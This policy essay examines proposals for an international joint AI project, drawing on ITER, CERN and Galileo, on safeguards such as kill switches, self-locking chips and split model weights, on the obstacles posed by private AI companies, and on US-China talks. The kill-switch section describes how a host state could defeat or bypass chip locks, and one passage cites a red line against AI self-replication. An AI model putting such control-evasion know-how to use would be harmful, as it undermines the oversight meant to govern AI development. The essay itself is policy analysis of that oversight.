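The United States left ITER, the experimental fusion reactor, while the partners were still designing it. The reactor, as then designed, would have cost about $10 billion to build. Congress ordered the withdrawal in 1998, according to the US National Academies. The American Institute of Physics reported that the energy secretary extended American participation for a year from July 1998 to finish some of the research.

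The other partners redesigned the reactor at half the cost, which made it attractive to the United States again, according to the American broadcaster VOA. In January 2003 President Bush announced that the country would rejoin the negotiations. The United States expected to pay about 10 percent of the construction cost, or $500 million, according to Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003).

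After the United States left the ITER fusion project, it had no part in the redesign, and by the time it returned, the proposed sites were all in Canada, Europe and Japan. The remaining partners lost American money and accepted a slightly less ambitious reactor, though it was also cheaper. Neither side lost much, because nobody had started building and no partner could leave with a working reactor.

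ITER's 2006 agreement (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) makes leaving much harder. The European side, as host, cannot withdraw at all. Other members can withdraw only after ten years, and they still owe their share of the construction cost. This may help explain why the United States has stayed while its costs have grown. It contributed more than $2.9 billion from 2007 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*.

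An AI project could copy ITER's rule on payment to discourage members from leaving to save money. It would be unwise to copy ITER's rule on inventions, because a member that left would keep its irrevocable licences to use other members' work in public fusion research.

#### Spain and CERN

Spain left CERN at the end of 1968 after years of asking for discounts. Its normal share was about 4 percent of the budget, or roughly 3 million Swiss francs a year. CERN halved this for 1964 and cut it by smaller amounts in later years, according to *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* (Aguilar-Benitez, 2023). In 1968 Spain said it would leave unless CERN halved its share for five years. Spain said it could not afford its share while the budget was rising to pay for a new accelerator, according to *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* in Physics Today.

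Spain's young community of experimental physicists suffered much more than CERN, which lost only a few percent of its income. Aguilar-Benitez recalls that three leading members of the Madrid group left and that some doctoral students stayed at CERN or moved to other laboratories. Help from a group at CERN was vital to those who remained.

Spain rejoined CERN in 1983, with reduced fees for six years. Experimental particle physics took off in Spain only after that, according to *Particle physics is thriving in Spain* (Jarlskog, 2003). By that time Spanish universities had stopped expanding quickly, so the new groups struggled to grow large enough for big collaborations.

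Spain suffered this setback even though CERN publishes its results, because Spanish scientists needed to work on the experiments, not just read about them. A country that left an AI project early, before its staff had learned to train models, might likewise take little away, while one that left late with an experienced team could take a great deal.

#### Britain and Galileo

Britain lost its place in Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, because it left the EU. It had invested £1.2 billion in the system, according to EU Reporter's *Brexit satellite disruption to cost UK £1 billion per day* (2020). Galileo has an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one for governments, the Public Regulated Service. RUSI's *Brexit in Space* explains that the encrypted service was for EU member states only.

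Britons can still use Galileo's open signal on their phones. But the UK government's *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme* confirms that Britain has no access to the encrypted service and no part in developing the system. Businesses based in Britain can't bid for new contracts, although their subsidiaries in the EU can.

In August 2018 the British government committed £92 million to study a system of its own to replace what it had lost, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2019). Inside GNSS's *The Rocky Road to a UK GNSS* reported that by September 2020 the government was looking for "new and alternative ways" to provide navigation services.

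The effect on the EU is less clear. While trying to stay in, the British government warned that excluding it could delay Galileo by up to three years and add up to €1 billion to the cost, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Brexit Effects Extend to Medium-Earth Orbit*. Mitchell (2026), in *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services*, reported that in July 2026 the encrypted service was still approaching its first operations. That doesn't prove the warning right, since large space projects often run late for other reasons.

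Galileo's remaining members could shut Britain out because they shared a service and kept control of it. An AI project that let members use a model but didn't give them the weights could likewise cut off a member that left. But members would also have to worry that the host might shut them out after they had paid.

### Whether anything could bind the host

ITER, CERN and Galileo all continued after a member left. If the United States left an AI project, it would probably take most of the engineers and chips, which might leave the other members with little to run. Forethought proposes several safeguards against an American takeover of the project.

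#### Kill switches

The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If a switch worked by sending a signal, the host could defeat it by cutting the cable. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that instead lock themselves unless they regularly receive new permission from other states. The host would gain nothing by blocking messages to such a chip. But if each permission lasted three months, a host that seized a data centre just after a renewal could use it for almost three months.

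The host could also keep inspectors out and tamper with the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build the protective casing for the other's chips, though they concede that physical protection is a much less established science than cryptography. They also describe a worse failure, in which a state secretly learns to bypass the locks and then refuses to renew everyone else's permissions, leaving it with the only working chips. Partly for this reason, they think an agreement that relies on verification would probably be more stable than one that relies on locks.

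The founders would also have to decide how many countries it takes to stop the project. If one were enough, New Zealand could halt all the work, and so could a hacker who stole its key. If a majority of the nine founders could keep the chips running, the United States would need only four allies to do so.

Forethought would put the switches only in the project's own data centres. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a host that had copied the model could run it elsewhere.

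#### Split model weights

To prevent copying, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each of the nine founders a part. At least six would have to agree to unlock the weights, so the United States would need five allies to open a stored copy.

Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible", which is difficult to meet because chips must decrypt the weights to use them. Half of the project's chips would be in the United States. Aarne and Petrie warn that compromising just one protected device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

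Even if the encryption were perfect, the host country would still have the project's staff. If the project hired an American company, the company's engineers would know how they had built the model and could train another on the company's own chips. Splitting the weights might therefore delay the United States by the length of a training run, which would help the allies only if they could do something useful in that time.

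#### Data centres abroad

Under Forethought's plan, the allies might be able to continue the project without the United States if it seized the data centres on its territory. They would still have the half of the project's computing power that was abroad, and they would hold eight parts of the weights, two more than they needed to unlock the model.

Placing data centres abroad would protect the allies better than a kill switch, which would only let them punish the United States. It would work only if enough engineers abroad could run and improve the model, so the project would have to train allied staff, which would increase the risk of leaks. The United States could still use its companies' chips and stop selling new ones to the allies, so it might soon move ahead again. The arrangement would also add host countries, each of which could seize the machines on its soil.

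China would gain little from these safeguards. As a later member of the alliance project, it would have no part of the weights and no access to the kill switches, so it would have to trust American allies to act on its behalf. If it demanded its own data centres and keys, the United States would fear that it could leave with the model.

#### Interim terms and renegotiation

A short-term agreement, such as Intelsat's interim one, limits how much each side risks before the next negotiation. But under Forethought's draft treaty, that negotiation could come after AGI, when the United States might no longer need its allies. Aarne and Petrie suggest that lagging states may prefer to bargain early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

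The founders could tie the talks to AI progress instead of a date, for example by requiring new terms before each much larger training run. The allies would then negotiate while the project still needed their money and chipmaking machines.

They would also need to settle what happens if the talks fail. If the old terms simply continued, the United States would keep its 52 percent and have little reason to offer more. If the project dissolved, the United States would keep its data centres and most of the staff. The allies would do better if training stopped until everyone agreed, but the United States would control much of the equipment used for training. It would be more likely to comply if the allies could continue the work without it.

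## Private AI companies as an obstacle to pooling by states

Governments that agreed to share AI would still have to obtain it from private companies, which own almost everything a joint project needs. Those companies have a participation constraint too. Suppose Anna the baker rents her oven from Dora. By merging, Anna and Ben would earn 10,000 euros more a year. If Dora demands an extra 12,000 a year for the merged shop to use the oven, the merger fails even though both bakers want it.

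### What the companies own

In a January 2026 essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that AI companies control the data centres, the frontier models and the expertise. But no single company has all three. Anthropic owns the weights of its Claude models but rents computing power, and it is not one of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion, probably because that figure includes more than leases.

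Buying the developers themselves would be extremely expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic Submits Secret S-1, Eyes October IPO At Near-Trillion Valuation* (2026). By September, Anthropic was describing a path to more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Google and Meta build their models inside much larger companies, so a government could buy Google DeepMind only if Google's parent company agreed to sell it.

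### Buying the companies

Buying Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $1.4 trillion would cost the US government about $2.4 trillion, roughly a third of federal spending in 2025. The net cost would be lower because the government would own the companies' future profits. But investors pay these prices because they expect the companies to sell AI worldwide and stay ahead of competitors. A joint project that slowed development or gave allies cheap access would earn less, and the United States would be giving up part of the lead it had paid for.

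The government would also have to take over the companies' leases or negotiate new ones, because the chips would still belong to someone else. Other countries could not buy the companies without American consent, since the United States can block foreign takeovers on security grounds.

### Contracts and equity

Hiring the companies, as Forethought suggests, would be much cheaper at first and would leave their ownership unchanged. But a company can turn down a contract, or keep ownership of what it develops under one, as Lockheed Martin did with the F-35's software.

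A training ban would make contracts harder to agree on. A company that lost a contract to build an Intelsat satellite could carry on with its other work, but an AI company that the project did not hire could lose its main business. That company would want compensation, or it would lobby the Senate to reject the treaty.

The project could pay such companies with shares in itself. If it bought Anthropic and OpenAI with the 23 percent that Forethought reserves for later buyers, the project would have to be worth more than $10 trillion for their owners to break even. Investors who expected AGI to create enormous wealth might accept, but others would want cash.

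A government can also buy shares in the companies. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded. The same share of Anthropic would have cost almost $97 billion in May 2026 and would not have given the government control of the company.

### Licences and emergency powers

Congress could push AI companies into a joint project, at little direct cost to the government, by banning large training runs without a licence and licensing only the companies that join. Belfield expects that regulators might eventually have this kind of power, approving frontier training runs in advance and letting only companies that comply accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. He proposes this to make AI safer, and thinks it is manageable because governments could concentrate on five to ten companies.

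Companies would probably sue. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, and courts usually base this on the market price. A rule that only restricts what owners may do is harder to challenge. Since *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court has judged such challenges by weighing the owner's loss and reasonable expectations, and the nature of the rule. A company that could still sell its existing models might well lose.

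An AI company would have a stronger case for compensation if the US government made it hand over its weights or training methods. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But it found no taking where Monsanto had submitted data to get permission to sell pesticides, knowing that the government might use or disclose it. The government could therefore try to make sharing a condition of a training licence. *Horne* (2015) made this legally riskier, because the Court ruled that raisin growers were owed payment for the part of their crop they had to give up in order to sell the rest.

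Emergency law could remove the owners' right to refuse. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, most of which Congress must renew periodically, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. This power would work better for getting chips and computing time than for seizing a laboratory, which would need a clearer basis in law. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

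Even if Congress authorised a seizure, the government would owe compensation. The government might need only a copy of the weights, which would leave the company with a working model. But if the project shared that copy with eight allies, the company would lose most of the advantage of having the model, and could claim compensation for that loss.

None of these laws would guarantee that the staff stayed. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, so researchers could resign and take their knowledge of how to train models with them.

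### COMSAT and a new industry

The United States avoided most of these problems with satellites because it acted before there was an industry to displace. COMSAT, the private company that represented the country in Intelsat, was a compromise between government departments. In 1961 the Defense Department wanted private ownership because it feared that legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments, and the Justice Department worried about a monopoly.

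Congress divided COMSAT's shares equally between telecommunications companies and the general public. Six of its 15 directors represented the companies, six represented the public shareholders, and the president appointed the other three. According to Forethought, the company raised $200 million (about $2 billion in today's money) when it first sold shares, and investors wanted more shares than it had to sell.

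AT&T had plans for a satellite network but no commercial satellite business for the government to buy. Congress could offer it and the other telephone companies half of a new venture, and the companies could keep their telephone businesses, which earned far more than satellites did at the time.

Congress could create a company like COMSAT to represent the United States in an AI project and let AI developers buy half of it. But if the project banned outside training, the developers would have to give up work that already earns them money. In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic alone at more than 480 times what COMSAT raised, adjusted for inflation. Governments will have to pay more if they wait until AI is more widely used.

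### Who controls Anthropic

Even a government with enough money could find it hard to gain control of Anthropic. When the company applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it described what Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls a "novel" structure with five kinds of share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
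| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, is meant to help balance profit against the company's stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four of its five seats are filled. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank CNAS.

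A government that bought every Class A share could not choose any director on its own, because the trust elects most of the board and the founders' share carries most of the votes for the remaining seats. Based on Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders together own only about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their holding, but this would not reduce their votes.

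If most of the founders could not agree on how to vote, their share would follow the split among Class A votes, giving ordinary shareholders more power. The founders' share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. The trust would still elect most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so a government might need to win over all three.

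This structure would protect Anthropic against a hostile purchase but could make a voluntary deal easier. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, a merger normally needs approval from the board and from shareholders with a majority of the votes. Four founders could provide that majority. The directors must consider the public benefit as well as profit, so they would have more freedom than most boards to join an international project that paid less than a private buyer. The same duty would allow them to refuse if they believed that the project would make AI more dangerous.

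Other companies have different owners, and a project would have to deal with each of them. Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American company with a Chinese one but do not explain how to get the owners' consent.

### Clashes and deals with Washington

Share classes do not protect a company from regulators. By July 2026 Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. In both cases the government acted without buying shares in the company or paying for its technology.

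The US government has also used its power as a customer. Earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Such sanctions can make a company lose government business, but they do not give the government the company's models.

The main deal between the White House and the AI companies left the companies in charge. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu reports that it also refers vaguely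 to future laws or regulations. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

### What company leaders asked for

In 2026 many leaders of AI companies asked for more international cooperation, which suggests that the companies are not the main obstacle to it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

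The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324, and the total eventually reached 1,386. Fudenberg and Koh call the signatories computer scientists, but the statement describes them as employees of frontier AI companies.

The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI also supported the idea as a company. OpenAI said the world might need to slow AI at some point, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools.

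The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is a much smaller step than a joint project. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or offer to share weights, chips or ownership. A company could support everything in the statement and still oppose merging with a competitor.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do so whatever others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He warned that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a pact to develop AI more slowly might look like one. In the third step, democratic governments would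 try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's Altman had already said on a podcast that companies might "have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July. After Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's essay, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

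In November, Amodei suggested a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). But he called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and wanted the United States to keep its export controls while it coordinated with China. In his first essay, he promised that pacing need not take away companies' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. A joint project with China would require the United States to give up much of that lead.

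The companies also have commercial reasons to support pacing. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. Company leaders have not promised to slow down on their own. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement because the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Such a plan is consistent with asking for a law that would bind everyone, but it means Anthropic will probably keep racing until there is one.

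### Whether the companies or the government stand in the way

The companies' resistance to a joint project has hardly been tested, since the US government has not asked them to join one. The government's actions suggest that the policy of competing comes mainly from the government itself. When officials considered a model too risky to release freely, they restricted it within weeks. When company leaders asked for international work on slowing AI, the president dismissed their fears and then settled for a voluntary accord.

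China's example suggests that private ownership is not the main obstacle to pooling. Its government has enough influence over its technology companies to tell them to stop buying an Nvidia chip, which should make pooling easier, yet it has not offered to merge their frontier work with anyone else's. Private partners can also help a project that does not threaten their business, as they did when they provided most of the initial money for Europe's joint laboratory.

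American companies may still influence what their government wants. They can lobby, and their taxes, exports and share prices give politicians reasons to protect them. This makes it hard to distinguish the government's preferences from the companies', but it does not let the companies block a government that has decided to act.

Private AI companies would become a serious obstacle if a US president did decide to pool AI development with other states. Congress would have to approve enormous payments or a licensing law that could survive a court challenge, and the researchers would have to be willing to stay. A project that began by hiring companies and let them keep their other work would meet the least resistance, but it would leave the United States with a complete AI industry outside the project, the outcome its partners would most want to prevent.

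## Why the great powers have committed so little so far

Neither the United States nor China appears to have offered money, computing power or models to a shared frontier project. Between 2023 and December 2026, the two governments held talks, agreed on a few principles and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both help pay for the ITER fusion reactor, so they can share an expensive project when they want to.

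### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called this a modest result because the form and content of the talks were both unclear.

When US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Washington treated them as a way to manage the risks of AI, while Beijing treated them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks.

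In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The two governments do not appear to have held another round of AI talks for almost two years. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, both sides said they would continue "mutually beneficial cooperation" in AI, as Xiao and colleagues recount, but they announced no project.

The talks resumed in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times before December:

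- **Beijing, May.** They agreed that their governments would discuss AI, China's foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- **Washington, September.** They set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.
- **Shenzhen, November.** They agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

Expectations for the new talks were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first round took place just before the Washington summit, as part of the two countries' trade negotiations.

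The White House said the regular dialogue was meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", in a fact sheet quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same two commitments, so the governments at least agree on what they committed to. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that they had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other.

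Reports of the Shenzhen meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. If the leaders did agree on guardrails, they have not said what these are.

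### Summits, the United Nations and researchers

The wider international meetings have produced declarations and advice. The United States and China signed the declaration of the first AI summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries and blocs signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026).

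In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the effects of AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. A month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. China supported multilateral oversight, and since neither body builds AI, it can support them without giving up any of its technology.

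In October 2026, *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research* (Daws, 2026) reported on the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. The 17 countries that endorsed it set out an agenda for government research that covers access to data, computing and research integrity. This is closer to pooling than a statement of principles is, but the agenda is about using AI in science, not jointly building frontier models.

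Britain made the most recent proposal on 30 November 2026, when the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain would be one of the nine founders of Forethought's alliance project, yet its government is asking for common principles rather than a seat in a joint laboratory.

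Researchers have cooperated more steadily than their governments. The Brookings Institution in the United States and Tsinghua University in China have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 and published a joint glossary of AI terms. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from both countries agreed on five "red lines" for AI, one of which is copying itself without human permission. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed a list of AI safety research priorities drawn up in Singapore.

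China Focus argues that this work has survived political tension because private foundations can pay for it and universities can host it. For the same reason, the work is weak evidence of what either government would be willing to share. China Focus also suggested that the Trump administration might never agree to a bilateral framework on AI, but the September agreement has since shown that this was too pessimistic.

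### No proposal is ready to adopt

People have offered at least five explanations for the lack of commitment, and each, if true, would leave different evidence in this record. The most hopeful is that nobody has yet given governments a good enough plan.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan that deals with doubts about feasibility and, especially, fits the incentives of companies and countries. He therefore gives the idea a low "policy readiness level". In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he explains that when a student asked why the idea was controversial, he replied that it could go against some parties' interests, but later decided that this was the wrong answer.

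Brundage offers a sketch to help fill the gap. A small but growing coalition of companies and countries would proceed roughly in this order:

1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. Speed up safety research and agree on a plan for safely building AI far beyond human ability.
3. Build that AI together.
4. Distribute smaller versions of it around the world.

Under this order, the leader gives up little at first, because better security also protects its lead. Companies could begin by sharing a site's power supply and guards while keeping their own chips. Brundage would also try dividing the project's technical secrets among its staff, so that anyone who left could take only some of them. He acknowledges that this might make the project harder for outsiders to trust.

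Lack of detail is probably not the main obstacle, because more detailed plans have not drawn much more interest from governments. Since Brundage wrote in late 2024, CFG has published a budget and a legal form for a European-led project, and Forethought has published a draft treaty. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have taken up either plan. European governments created a joint laboratory, but it is far smaller than the one CFG wanted.

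Forethought's treaty leaves out exit terms and an important voting rule, so an official could still call these plans unready. But governments often fill such gaps themselves once they want a project to go ahead. The members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, for example, settled its terms and opened it little more than two years after Xi proposed it.

Brundage's argument also depends on the explanations it is supposed to replace, because a plan can fit every member's incentives only if some terms would satisfy them all. If the United States insists on being able to act without China's consent and China insists on a veto, a more detailed treaty will not help. More detail would help most where the governments' interests already overlap, as they may on secure chips.

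### Companies hold the assets

Private ownership is not the main obstacle. Governments have not tried to pool AI and been refused by the companies, and they have not offered even what they already control, such as public money and government supercomputers.

The US government can get a company to act quickly, as it did when it pressed Anthropic to disable two models over what the Washington Examiner described as a hacking incident linked to China. But disabling a model is much easier than taking it over, so the companies' power to refuse a takeover remains untested.

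### The laggard distrusts the terms

A state that distrusted the terms would refuse them or make a counter-offer. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan and proposed its own. The United States has made China no such offer, so China's distrust is untested, although the Soviet example and China's wish for independent technology both make it likely.

China could have proposed a shared project on its own terms, but instead it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which does not ask members to pool frontier development. China may expect the United States to refuse to join a deeper project, or may not want to share its own best work. Its leaders' public statements are consistent with either explanation.

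Future talks could raise sharing indirectly. Brookings lists China's access to American models and the American controls on chips among the questions the two governments need to address. China could ask for access to the models or looser chip controls as a concession in trade talks. That would give it some of what a shared project could offer without requiring it to join one or alter its own programme.

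### Officials doubt the stakes

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). He was more balanced in Shenzhen, where he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. If doubt about the danger were the main obstacle, we would expect a government that worried more to have offered more.

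The Biden administration provides a rough test of whether a government more worried about AI safety would commit more. It issued an executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked within hours of taking office, and created an AI Safety Institute, which Trump's officials renamed. Yet Biden does not appear to have offered any country a share in a frontier project either, and his administration wrote the worldwide chip rule that angered allies. The test is imperfect because AI was much less capable then, so even worried officials had less reason to act.

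American officials think AI matters. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. The administration worries far more about losing to China, a fear that discourages sharing, than about losing control of AI, the fear that would encourage it.

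Even a government that feared AI might want to keep the technology's most dangerous abilities. Werbach points out that AI could find unknown software flaws for use in cyberattacks or persuade people to become spies. Each country would fear the other having these abilities, but he doubts that either would give them up.

### The leader values its lead too highly

A leading state that cared most about keeping its lead would accept measures against shared dangers if they required little of it, but would refuse anything that helped its rival catch up. It would also keep tightening its controls on technology even while relations improved.

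In September Trump accepted a channel for reporting incidents but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). New US chip controls took effect in November, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the controls would test the improvement in relations.

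The chip rule is better evidence of the American wish to stay ahead than the speeches are. Bessent had reason to sound tough before a negotiation, but the rule cost American chip companies potential sales and risked spoiling a summit. Biden's officials also restricted chips, so the wish to stay ahead has outlasted a change of president, while official concern about safety has not. Of the five explanations, the wish to stay ahead best fits the fact that the United States and China have no joint project.

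The United States has no joint project with its allies, even though a plan like Belfield's would leave Washington in control and might lengthen its lead. A simple reason is that it sees little need for one while its companies can pay for their own work and sell AI abroad. Brundage's argument is more persuasive for a project with allies than for one with China, because the interests of the United States and its allies overlap much more. Washington might at least consider a plan that showed what it would gain from its allies beyond what it can already buy from them.
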